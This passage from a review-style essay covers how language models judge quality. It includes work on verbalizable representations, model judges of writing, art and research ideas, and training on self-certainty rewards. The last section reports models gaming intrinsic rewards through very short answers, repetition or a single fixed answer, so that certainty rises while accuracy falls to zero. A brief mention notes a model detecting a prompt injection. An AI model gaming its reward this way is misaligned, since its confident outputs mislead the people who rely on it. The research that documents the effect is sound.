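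Gemma behaved much more consistently in the PANL study, nearly always changing an answer it had just called wrong, though the tasks differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. One plausible reason for the difference is that revising a rejected answer follows from the verdict, whereas declining to answer requires the model to combine its confidence with a penalty and work out a threshold.

### What a model is in a position to say

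People can describe some of what goes on in their brains and use it for deliberate reasoning, but they can't do this with most of it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces research on whether language models have a similar division. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, presents the Jacobian lens, a method for finding words that a model is ready to say but has not said. Its examples come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model whose activations the company can read.

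The method starts with the activations $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ and asks how a small change in them would alter the final layer, at the same position and at all later ones. The researchers average this effect over positions and a thousand different texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying $h_\ell$ by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual final step gives a ranked list of words. Averaging removes whatever is peculiar to one text and leaves the model's general readiness to produce a word if the context calls for it. The method can also find meaningful words in some earlier layers where the logit lens output is unreadable.

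Some of the words the lens shows are assessments of the text the model is reading. When Sonnet 4.5 read code containing a bug, the lens showed that the model had registered the bug. It also showed the model flagging suspicious search results as an attempted prompt injection. The model had written nothing about either text at that point, but its judgements were already in a form it could put into words.

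Most of what the model represents lies outside this set. When the set was suppressed, the model could still write fluently and parse its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. A probe can read information inside or outside the set. If a sense of quality lies outside it, a researcher could decode that sense but the model could not report it, so asking the model for its reasons would not help.

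Some evidence suggests that the representations a model can report also guide what it does. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved in uninterrupted conversations, and removing the corresponding representations mostly undid the improvement. The experiment tested conduct, so a similar one on quality would be more informative here.

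The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the network, and the researchers describe it as approximate and incomplete. It could still help explain the PANL results. In Gemma, the PANL probe's score had a correlation of 0.91 with the margin of the yes-or-no verdict but only 0.60 with stated confidence. The lower correlation with stated confidence may arise partly because the model can't put some of the signal at PANL into words, or because it tends to give round numbers such as 90% or 95%. Comparing the probe's direction with the lens's directions for words like "wrong" could help tell these explanations apart.

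## Judgements of taste in writing, art and research

An editor can often tell within a page that a story is good, and other editors may agree with her before any of them can say why. This sense of quality is harder to test than a sense of whether an answer is correct, because there is no answer key. Researchers have to compare a model's taste with that of people, who disagree with each other.

### What "correct" can mean when people disagree

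Suppose a share $p$ of readers prefers poem A to poem B, where $p$ is at least one half. The chance that two random readers agree is

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

With $p = 0.7$, two readers agree 58% of the time. A judge that always picks the more popular poem matches a random reader 70% of the time, and no judge can do better.

A majority vote among a few readers can go against the poem that most readers prefer. If three readers vote independently and each has a 70% chance of preferring poem A, then A wins with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. A judge that always picks the poem most readers prefer would therefore be marked wrong on about 22% of such pairs.

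In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven people choose the better of two chatbot answers in 21 cases. On average, two of these people agreed only 57.6% of the time. The researchers had picked cases on which language models disagreed, so people probably agree more on ordinary pairs of answers.

A judge can also match human labels more often than individual people do without having better taste. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) checked how often each rater's score matched the rounded average of the other raters' scores. On a set of long answers to questions, the raters matched that average 55.4% of the time, while the models matched the human labels 65–72% of the time. But a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched the labels 68.1% of the time.

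Many studies drop cases on which raters disagree. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but the results then cover only judgements of taste that people share.

### Thirty texts from Nobel laureates to forum posts

Moëll began his study of literary quality by having DeepSeek R1 sort 30 texts, five from each of six tiers: literary fiction, prestige journalism, news, blogs, social media and anonymous forums. The source of a text determined its tier, and no readers rated the texts. R1 put 24 of the 30 in the right tier, and its accuracy averaged 79.3% over five repetitions.

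Much of this could be genre recognition. A model can recognise an anonymous forum post by its format without any sense of how good it is. R1 also named the author or the work in six of its reasoning traces, all for texts in the top two tiers. To test whether fame raised the scores, Moëll wrote imitations of five literary authors with new characters and settings. Over five runs, the originals averaged 9.3 out of 10 and the imitations 7.8, but he points out that the imitations really are worse. Their scores also varied a lot, with 9.0 for the Toni Morrison imitation and 5.8 for the Kazuo Ishiguro one, so R1 didn't simply mark down whatever it failed to recognise.

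In his second experiment, he damaged one feature at a time in five famous passages. Breaking up the sentence structure lowered R1's score by 2.8 points on average, making the voice generic by 2.3, flattening the rhythm by 2.0 and removing imagery by 0.6. The drops varied by author. Making the voice generic lowered the score of Virginia Woolf's passage by 5.7 points and George Orwell's by only 0.4. R1's scores therefore depend on how the prose is built, even for passages that may be in its training data. But nobody collected readers' ratings of the damaged versions, and a model that merely gave long, complex sentences higher scores would also mark down broken ones.

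R1's reasoning traces were 25% longer on average when it chose the wrong tier. The 30 traces totalled 36,663 characters, which implies averages of roughly 1,160 characters for right answers and 1,450 for wrong ones. The difference is about 50 words, and the average for wrong answers is based on six traces.

Moëll compares this with the jam study, in which people who analysed their reasons agreed less with experts. The longer traces could mean that deliberation led R1 away from a good first impression, but they fit equally well with some texts being harder to place. R1 classified essays by Joan Didion and Orwell as literary fiction instead of journalism, and it often confused social media with forum posts. A text on the border between two tiers leaves more to discuss and is easier to misplace, even if the discussion does no harm.

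Moëll collected R1's answers only with reasoning. To separate these explanations, a researcher could have R1 classify the same texts without reasoning, with a short chain of thought and with a long one. If deliberation causes the errors, R1 should classify the six problem texts correctly when it answers without reasoning. If the texts are just hard, it should get them wrong even then.

### Do reasons help with creative writing?

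A larger study seems to show that reasoning improves taste. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, which has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts in eight genres. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and trained annotators scored them from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point. They also removed texts with serious errors and pairs with very different lengths.

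One study tested seven reward models, which developers train on preferences to score other models' answers. Four output a number directly, and three write their reasoning first. The abstract reports 52.7% accuracy for the first kind and 81.8% for the second, but the first figure is an average over four models and two languages, while the second is the best result of a single model in one language.

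| Model | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Four reward models that score directly, average | 53.1% | 52.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, reasons first | 50.3% | 56.8% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B, reasons first | 62.6% | 62.5% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, reasons first | 73.3% | 81.8% |
| Fourteen general models as judges, average | 52.0% | 55.5% |

All six results for the reasoning reward models average 64.6%, which is a lead of 12 points rather than 29, and most of that lead comes from one model. Another model of the same size also reasons first but does about as well as the direct scorers, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation. The reward models also differ in their training. Among the 14 general judges, Ying and colleagues found that reasoning models had no advantage. The results table probably contains a copying error, because two of the direct scorers have identical English figures in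 every genre.

Some individual direct scorers and general judges scored far from chance, although Ying and colleagues describe both groups as statistically no better than chance. Their description is true of the averages at most. One direct scorer was right on 62.6% of 1,200 English pairs, well above chance, while OpenAI's o3 was right on only 42.0% of 600 Chinese pairs. A judge that far below 50% is consistently favouring different writing from what the annotators liked, rather than guessing.

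The paper's claim that models are wildly unstable between genres is weaker than it looks. Two of the most extreme figures, 18.2% and 81.8% on Chinese poetry, are what 2 and 9 right answers out of 11 would give. Some pairs may also differ in more than taste. The typical rejected Chinese text scored 1, which the annotators' guidelines allow for texts with significant issues, such as being in the wrong language.

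Two other benchmarks gave contrary results. In *RMGAP* (2026), reward models that write text did worse on writing than on reasoning tasks. One of them scored 65.7% on reasoning and 62.4% on writing, while a strong direct scorer got 65.9% on reasoning and 67.7% on writing. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) found that direct scorers generally did better on preferences between long texts, while models that write their judgements did better on mathematical reasoning. The one very good result in WritingPreferenceBench therefore seems to reflect that particular reward model more than a general rule about taste.

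### Opinionated reasoning about pictures

The clearest case of reasons making taste worse comes from art. In *Multimodal LLMs Can Reason about Aesthetics in Zero-Shot* (Jiang and Chen, 2025), ten image programs each redrew given pictures in given styles. Eighteen people with a general knowledge of fine art chose the better of two results, about 80,000 times in all, and three commercial models from 2024 made the same kind of choice. Jiang and Chen turned the choices into rankings and correlated the models' rankings with the people's.

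The models named the winner either immediately, after an ordinary chain of thought, or after following a procedure that Jiang and Chen call ArtCoT. In each cell, the first number is the correlation for ranking the ten programs, and the second is for ranking the pictures within a single task.

| Model | Winner at once | Ordinary chain of thought | ArtCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.395 / 0.328 | 0.415 / 0.299 | 0.630 / 0.591 |
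| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.341 / 0.312 | 0.293 / 0.108 | 0.598 / 0.492 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.496 / 0.479 | 0.206 / 0.376 | 0.705 / 0.624 |

Ordinary reasoning lowered the average correlation from 0.41 to 0.30 for programs and from 0.37 to 0.26 for pictures. Most of the drop came from Gemini on programs and Claude on pictures, while GPT-4o hardly changed. Correlations based on a ranking of only ten programs are also noisy.

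Jiang and Chen blame how the models reasoned. The models decided quickly and justified their choice with words such as "feels" and with interpretations the picture didn't support. With ArtCoT, the model first describes the subject, the style and both pictures in detail. It then acts as a critic, using those notes to assess technique, style and emotional effect, and a last step extracts the winner. Subjective words fell from 17–21% of the text to 5–7%.

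ArtCoT clearly worked in this test, but the explanation is less certain. Its prompts ask for objective analysis, so subjective words would become rarer whether or not they had done any harm. ArtCoT answers are also several times longer, but length alone probably doesn't explain the gain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about as much in its own reasoning mode as Claude 3.5 did with ArtCoT, and its correlation for programs was only 0.285. Leaving out ArtCoT's critic lowered the correlation from 0.739 to 0.531, and leaving out the description lowered it to 0.630.

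The human rankings also leave out much of the disagreement about taste. Jiang and Chen discarded 20.1% of the choices because people were nearly evenly split, and another 15.3% because the preferences were circular (A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A).

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason about Visual Persuasion?*, found the same effect when open-weight models judged whether an image would persuade people of a message. Writing a rationale first lowered accuracy for three of four models, by up to 8.3 points. The rationales often relied on shortcuts. For the message "Make coffee at home", one model called an image persuasive because it showed a coffee machine, although the annotators weren't persuaded.

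Lee and colleagues then trained the models on about 820 labelled images. Accuracy rose from 51–65% to 72–75% when the training data contained only people's labels, and to 73–76% when it also contained varied rationales written by larger models. Labels alone therefore accounted for nearly all of the improvement. When the label-trained models had to write a rationale before judging, their accuracy fell by 5.5–9.4 points.

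### Picking the better research idea

Research taste is easier to test than taste in writing or art, because results eventually show whether a judgement was right. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods that an AI paper had compared on several benchmarks. A language model reads a description of each method, without the results, and predicts which one did better on more of the benchmarks.

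OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right on about 52% of 1,585 test pairs. After fine-tuning on only the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs, and with help from a program that finds related papers, it was right on 77%. Training it to write a chain of thought before its prediction worked less well. The researchers trained it on its own chains that had led to right answers, and accuracy was only 48%. They suspect that the chains were unsound, since the model was so poor at the task before fine-tuning.

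Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing, but their scoring rule makes that doubtful. They show each pair in both orders and count a prediction as right only if it is right both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, and one that always picked the first idea would score 0. A score of 52% could come from a model that is consistent on 70% of pairs and right on 74% of those. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar jump for the open-weight Qwen3-8B, from 20.1% before training to 77.1% after. The 20.1% more likely reflects position bias or unusable answers than a tendency to prefer the worse idea.

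The comparison with people used 45 pairs on language processing. Five researchers judged each pair, and their majority vote was right on 22 (48.9%). The fine-tuned system was right on 29 (64.4%). That is a gap of only seven pairs, and the system's true accuracy on such pairs could plausibly lie anywhere from 50% to 78%. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each pair. Their individual votes matched the majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues liken to the agreement between conference reviewers. But each vote counts towards the majority it is compared with, so five people tossing coins would match it 69% of the time. The researchers' agreement was not far above that, so they had little shared taste on these pairs for a model to learn.

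To limit leakage, at least one idea in every test pair appeared after the model's training data ended, and the search program could find only earlier papers. The researchers also added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, which barely affected accuracy. They then had a language model propose hundreds of other features the system might exploit, such as specialised or mathematical content. Accuracy averaged 81.3% where such a feature favoured the winning idea and 68.5% where it favoured the loser, so the system uses these features somewhat but doesn't depend on them. On 33 unpublished ideas it was right 21 times, and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

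### Predicting which paper people will cite

Citations provide far more data than experiments, but they measure how much attention a paper gets. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs of papers. The two papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had many more citations than the other. They trained open-weight models to read both titles and abstracts, write out their reasoning and pick the more cited paper. A prediction again counted as correct only if the model picked the right paper whichever one was shown first.

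| Test | Qwen3-30B before | Qwen3-30B after |
|---|---|---|
| Papers up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Conference review scores | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

GPT-5.4, with reasoning and no special training, scored 81.6% on the first test. So large models already predict citations well, and training lets a much smaller model match them. The gains persisted on papers published after the models' release, and on pairs where both papers were linked to the same faculty member or covered similar topics. Models trained only on computer science also improved on mathematics and physics.

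The study has no human comparison, so it doesn't show whether an experienced researcher would match 83%. Results from simpler baselines are mixed. *MIRAI* (2026) cites earlier work in which a classifier reached 80% using only a numerical summary of the title and abstract, but on a different task, deciding whether a paper fell above or below a citation cut-off. In *SciImpact* (2026), a small model fine-tuned on scientific text scored only 56.8% on citations. Descriptions of software and datasets sometimes state how popular they are, so that study also tested removing badges, star counts and words such as "trending", which hardly changed the results.

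The trained model learns to forecast popularity. In one published example, it reasons about how general the topic is and whether interest in it will last. This knowledge is useful and part of what people mean by research taste, but it would count against a correct paper on an unfashionable question. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that citations also miss papers whose influence comes late.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) tests taste more broadly, by comparing AI agents' ideas with those in researchers' papers from 2026. The agents could search only literature up to 2025, and some of the models came out before 2026, so those models can't have seen the papers. Models whose citations were closer to the researchers' tended to have ideas that were further from theirs, so knowing which earlier work matters may be a separate skill from knowing what to do next.

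### Noticing a quality and valuing it

Two people can see the same things in a text and still disagree about whether it is good. Cao and colleagues separate seeing a text's attributes from judging its overall quality. They had 21 models, most with open weights, choose the better answer in 50,013 pairs and also compare the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and correctness.

For one pair of answers about home workouts, 8 of the 19 models without severe position bias preferred one answer and 11 preferred the other. All 19 rated answer B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight rated answer A more insightful. The models identified the same differences but weighted them differently. When two models chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. The seven people also agreed more often on attributes (92.8%) than on which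 answer was better (57.6%).

The average overstates how uniformly models assess the attributes, because it counts only clear verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped, and some of the 87 attributes are easy to judge. Models that disagreed about the winner agreed 91.5% of the time on which answer was more harmful but only 64.2% of the time on which was more factually accurate, so their assessments do differ on some of the most important qualities.

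To measure what each model values, Cao and colleagues used logistic regression to predict its overall choices from its attribute comparisons. The fitted weights show how much each attribute counts in a model's choices, but not what happens inside the model. The weights were almost the same when fitted on different halves of a model's choices, but they differed considerably between models. Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

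Replacing the weights a model gave to different attributes with weights fitted to human or benchmark labels raised average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0%, without changing the model or the attributes it detected. The right weights also depend on the labels, since the preferred answers tended to be wordier in one dataset and shorter in another. Many of the gaps between probes and verdicts could arise in the same way, if a probe uses the attributes the model has detected and learns from the labels only how much weight to give each one.

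### A sense of quality, an average or a style?

A model's taste could be a sense of quality that holds up where popular opinion and style mislead, a learned average of what people have liked, or a preference for certain styles. The evidence fits a learned average best, with each model adding preferences of its own. Models do well at predicting citations and reviews, which are averages of many people's reactions, and training on labels helps more reliably than reasoning does. The individual preferences show up in the stable weights that differ between models, and in o3's below-chance results on Chinese writing. No study here establishes that a model has the first kind of taste. Wen and colleagues come closest, because they use experimental results to determine which idea is better, but their system had to learn from thousands of past outcomes.

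Models also share mistakes, whether or not they reason. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Jev, a commercial model that returns only probabilities for the permitted answers, without written reasons. On the cases where Jev was most confident and wrong, models that could reason gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. This suggests that the models apply a common standard with or without written reasons. The cases include chemistry answers and health advice as well as essays and conversations, so the result isn't specific to taste. Some of the shared errors may also come from noisy labels or a common tendency to score too low.

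An experiment to tell the three explanations apart would need unpublished texts, so that no model could recognise them, and separate ratings from experts and ordinary readers. Each explanation predicts a different pattern in a model's immediate preferences:

| Pair of texts | Sense of quality | Average of readers' preferences | Preference for a style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same style, but one has a flaw that experts notice and readers miss | Prefers the sound text | No preference | No preference |
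| Plain and ornate versions that both groups rate equally | No preference | No preference | Prefers its usual style |
| Same style, but readers favour the text that experts rate lower | Prefers the experts' choice | Prefers the readers' choice | No preference |

Researchers could measure the model's preference as the margin between the two answers, averaged over both orders, and then repeat the test after a chain of thought. They would need several experts to judge each pair, to confirm that the experts agree more often than chance. A model that sides with the experts might still have learned the average opinion of critics from their reviews. The hardest version of the test would therefore use a form of writing that no critic has reviewed, such as stories written to rules invented for the experiment.

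## Using the signal to select answers and to train models

Best-of-N selection uses a quality signal to rank answers the model has already written. It doesn't change the model, so the signal stays about as accurate as it was in testing. Training on the signal changes the model in whatever way raises the signal, which can happen without the answers getting better. Most of the evidence below comes from open-weight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, with quality measured as correctness in mathematics or code.

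### What self-certainty measures

Much of this work uses self-certainty, which measures how concentrated a model's next-token probabilities are, averaged over an answer. For an answer of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $|V|$ possible tokens,

$$\text{self-certainty} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}(U \,\|\, p_t) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v} \log\big(|V|\,p_t(v)\big)$$

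where $p_t$ is the model's distribution at position $t$ and $U$ gives every token the same probability. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are.

For a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a score of about 2.08 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), while 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 give about 0.05. The score doesn't measure whether the favoured token is right. A model that gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.97 as the capital of Australia scores the same as one that gives 0.97 to the correct answer, "Canberra".

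The formula also gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so the score depends heavily on how close to zero the probabilities of unlikely tokens are. Probabilities of 0.4999, 0.4999, 0.0001 and 0.0001 give 3.57 nats, more than the first example, although the model is evenly split between two tokens. A model can therefore have high self-certainty without favouring any single token.

### Choosing among finished answers

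Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, cite two passive uses of confidence. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) use self-certainty for best-of-N selection. DeepConf (2025) discards chains of thought with low confidence and stops unpromising ones early, which also saves computation.

The usual alternative is majority voting, which keeps the most common final answer. It requires answers that can be compared automatically, such as numbers. It doesn't work for essays or code because two responses are almost never identical. Self-certainty can rank any set of texts.

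Selection helps more when the signal is better at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. Suppose a model is right half the time, and a program keeps whichever of two answers the model is more confident in. Both answers are right 25% of the time, and exactly one is right 50% of the time. When exactly one is right, the program keeps it with a probability equal to the AUC. With an AUC of 0.76, which Gemma's token probabilities reached on trivia, accuracy rises from 50% to 63%. But that AUC was measured across different questions, so it partly reflects the signal's ability to separate easy questions from hard ones. If the AUC within a single question is 0.60, accuracy rises only to 55%.

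Majority voting is hard to beat where it applies. If eight of sixteen answers agree on the right number and the eight wrong ones all differ, the vote is always right. Choosing the answer with the highest confidence score would be right about 88% of the time, assuming the scores are normally distributed and have an AUC of 0.76. Confidence can help when wrong answers agree with each other. If three answers are 12 and two are 15, the correct number, weighting each vote by confidence selects 15 when the model is much more confident in those two answers.

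### Training on self-certainty

Zhao, Kang and colleagues introduced Intuitor in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025). It is a form of reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more probable when they earn a higher reward, and its only reward is self-certainty. The model writes a group of answers to each question, eight in Lu and colleagues' experiments. A program then compares each answer's self-certainty $c_i$ with the rest of the group:

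$$A_i = \frac{c_i - \text{mean}(c)}{\text{standard deviation}(c)}$$

The update makes the tokens of an answer more probable if $A_i$ is positive and less probable if it is negative, without checking whether the answer is right. Because $A_i$ is relative to the group, at least one answer nearly always gets a positive value, even when all eight are wrong. A standard way to train models to reason, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), uses the same procedure with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

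Lu and colleagues trained three models on MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested them on 12 mathematics and science benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy at each method's best checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training). The method in the third column rewards agreement with the majority answer.

| Model | Before training | Intuitor | Majority answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
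| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 35.6% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 43.7% | 43.8% |

Intuitor achieved around 90% of the gain from correct answers for the two Qwen models, but less than 10% for Llama. These gains still depended partly on labels, because picking the best checkpoint requires correct answers.

Some of the improvement may also be in presentation. Qwen2.5-Math's accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems rose from 33.0% to 76.1%. A model that can solve a problem but often fails to state its answer in the expected form will gain from almost any training that makes its output more regular. Earlier research attributes much of the early gain from such rewards to learning the right format, as He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) note in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*

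### Why sharpening helps at first

He and colleagues study intrinsic rewards, which a program computes from the model's own outputs without outside information. They argue that all of them sharpen the model's initial distribution, making its favoured answers more probable and the others less so. Their main example gives a reward of 1 to every answer that matches the majority and 0 to the rest. Training usually includes a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the earlier model. If the majority answer has probability $p$, the best possible result of one round of training is

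$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the probability of a majority answer that starts at 0.60 rises to 0.80, then 0.92, then 0.97 over three updates. If the majority answer is right, the model is then nearly always right. If it is wrong, a right answer that started at 0.40 falls to 0.03. Real updates move only part of the way each time, but in the same direction.

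Whether this raises accuracy depends on how often the model's most common answer is right. Suppose a model answers each of 70 questions correctly 60% of the time, and each of another 30 correctly 30% of the time, favouring a single wrong answer on those. Its average accuracy is 51%, which rises to 70% if training makes it always give its most common answer. If the numbers of questions are reversed, accuracy falls from 39% to 30%. A majority vote with the untrained model would also have scored 70% and 30%, so in this simple account, training only makes the model give the answer the vote would have chosen.

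He and colleagues tested the idea by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. On 22 of them, the model's most probable answer stayed right or stayed wrong. It changed from wrong to right on two and from right to wrong on one.

Training on one problem can also help with others. He et al. trained the model separately on each of six problems where the most rewarded answer was mostly wrong, and it began to solve two problems it had not trained on. But they chose two problems that the model had already learned to solve when it trained on them alone. The result therefore shows that sharpening can carry over to problems where the model already leans towards the right answer, but gives little evidence about other problems.

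### Why accuracy can fall to zero

Training a model to agree with itself sometimes reduces its accuracy to zero. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen2.5-1.5B for agreement among its answers, and its accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 71.8% to 0% within 20 steps (updates to the model) as its final answers converged on one dominant group. If training only strengthened the model's original most common answer to each question, accuracy would settle at the share of questions where that answer was right. One reason it can fall further is that all questions share the same model parameters, so training can find a response that earns the reward on every question, such as always answering "7".

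A certainty reward can also favour an answer that was rare to begin with. Lu and colleagues construct an example in which a model starts with one of three tokens. Token B is wrong and has a probability of 0.80, C is right and has 0.19, and W is wrong and has 0.01. The model is most certain about what follows W and least certain about what follows B. Training multiplies the weights of B, C and W by 1, $e^{\theta}$ and $e^{2\theta}$, and $\theta$ keeps growing, so the probability of the right answer is

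$$p(C) = \frac{0.19\,e^{\theta}}{0.80 + 0.19\,e^{\theta} + 0.01\,e^{2\theta}}$$

Accuracy rises from 19% to 52% at $\theta = 2.19$, as C overtakes the less certain B. By $\theta = 4$ accuracy has fallen to 25%, because W has overtaken C, and it then heads towards zero. Certainty keeps increasing throughout the decline. The example is artificial, but it shows that a single unchanging reward can make accuracy rise and then fall. It also shows a limit of He and colleagues' description, since W, which eventually dominates, started with a probability of only 1%.

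### How different rewards fail

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, rewarding the majority answer worked at least as well as rewarding correct answers. Later, accuracy on competition problems fell while the reward kept rising. They varied four training settings for each of five rewards, and performance eventually declined in nearly every combination. The most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps.

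| Reward | What raises it | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | Giving the most common final answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Concentrated next-token probabilities | Slow decline |
| Probability of the whole answer | A high product of token probabilities | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Little spread in the next-token probabilities | Repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability | Repetition |

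The failures mostly follow from the formulas. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token answer 0.00003, so rewarding the product of the token probabilities favours stopping early. Averaging over tokens removes that incentive but favours repetition, because once a phrase has appeared several times, it is easy to predict and each repeat raises the average. The average log-probability in the last row is the fluency measure defined at the start.

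Other experiments found different failures with the same rewards. Self-certainty declined slowly in He and colleagues' tests, but in Joarder and colleagues' tests it shortened Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers from about 990 tokens to templates of about 100 within 60 steps. The formula shows which shortcuts are available, but the model, task and training settings seem to affect which one the model learns and how fast.

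### When certainty rises and accuracy doesn't

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 6,753 programming problems. They compared four certainty rewards, all averaged over tokens, with a reward for passing tests. Early results on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, were good. The model trained with the token-level entropy reward scored 16.6% after 30 steps, while the one trained on test results scored 15.4% after 100. But scores under every certainty reward then levelled off or fell, and the model trained with the self-certainty reward dropped to 9.3% by step 200. Under the certainty rewards, answers shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, compared with about 5,300 for the model trained on test results.

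Jin and colleagues then checked whether certainty still separated correct programs from incorrect ones by having the models write eight programs for each problem after 105 training steps. Training on self-certainty had raised the certainty scores for both kinds of program, and the two sets of scores overlapped more than in the model trained on test results. The other three certainty rewards had the same effect.

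This also matters for passive use, because certainty is less useful for ranking answers in a model trained on its own certainty than in one trained on test results. The comparison doesn't include the original model, so some of the difference may exist because training on test results made certainty more informative.

Lu and colleagues report the largest divergence between certainty and accuracy. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor, the model's average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 between steps 30 and 80, while its accuracy on MATH fell from 73.4% to 0%. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy also fell to zero as its certainty rose.

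One of their examples asks for the sum of the proper divisors of the sum of the proper divisors of 284. The proper divisors of 284 are 1, 2, 4, 71 and 142, which add up to 220, and those of 220 add up to 284. At its best checkpoint, the model got this right with a self-certainty of 93.7. By the end of training, it calculated that 284 divided by 2 is 142 but left 142 out of its list, checked the incomplete list several times, and gave a wrong answer with a self-certainty of 101.6.

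That wrong answer took 3,641 tokens, although the model could write only 3,072 during training. Some of the fall to zero may therefore come from answers that were cut off at the limit, though one example isn't enough to tell. The drop was also smaller in another of the paper's comparisons, where Intuitor fell from 69.7% to 62.7%.

### Combining two rewards

Joarder and colleagues tried to prevent collapse by rewarding self-certainty and agreement together. Agreement is measured only from the final answers, and self-certainty doesn't depend on whether those answers match, so a shortcut that raises one reward may not raise the other. They put the two rewards on a common scale before adding them. Without this step, self-certainty had roughly ten times as much influence on the updates as agreement.

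With both rewards, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on GSM8K stayed between 65% and 73% until step 200, but fell from 56.6% at step 240 to 1.1% at step 260. Joarder and colleagues then added a regulariser that penalises changes in the probabilities of the 2% of tokens most responsible for making the model's output less varied. The next table shows how much of its best GSM8K accuracy each model still had at the end of training.

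| Model and number of steps | Correct answers | Intuitor | Both rewards with regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 340 | 97.7% | 0% | 88.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 340 | 98.0% | 0% | 95.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 240 | 99.1% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, 200 | 99.0% | 80.9% | 97.8% |

This is a large improvement, but each result comes from a single run, and the runs may be too short to rule out collapse. In 340 steps, the model worked on about 43,000 questions, counting repeats. The most stable run by He and colleagues collapsed after about 68,000.

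It is also unclear why the regulariser works. Changing the penalty's strength by a factor of 200 made little difference. The selected tokens are exempt from the usual cap on how much a single update can reward a change, so the penalty may not be the only reason the regulariser works.

### Rewarding fewer answers

Lu and colleagues' own fix, Selective Internal Feedback (SIF), requires more evidence before rewarding an answer. It sorts an answer's tokens from most to least certain and averages their certainty in ten windows of 100 tokens. One answer beats another if its average is higher in at least eight windows. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the other answers to the same question, and 0 otherwise. Training ignores answers shorter than 550 tokens and groups in which every answer has the same reward.

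At the end of training, SIF's average accuracy over the 12 benchmarks was 26.2% for Llama, 39.2% for Qwen2.5-Math and 45.3% for Qwen3. All three figures are higher than Intuitor's best. The two Qwen results are also higher than those from training on correct answers, even though SIF doesn't use any. All methods used only one pass over MATH, so training on correct answers may have had room to improve.

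To test which parts of SIF matter, Lu and colleagues removed the windows and the minimum length and compared only each answer's average self-certainty. After 40 steps of training on benchmark questions, this version's average accuracy was 46.8%, just below the full method's 47.2%. With eight answers, an answer must beat at least six of the other seven to beat three quarters of them, so only the top two earn a reward. But when Lu and colleagues tested this same reward separately on MATH for 115 steps, under the name Top-2, accuracy peaked at 75.9% and ended at 6.1%. The 40-step test may therefore badly understate how much the windows and the minimum length contribute.

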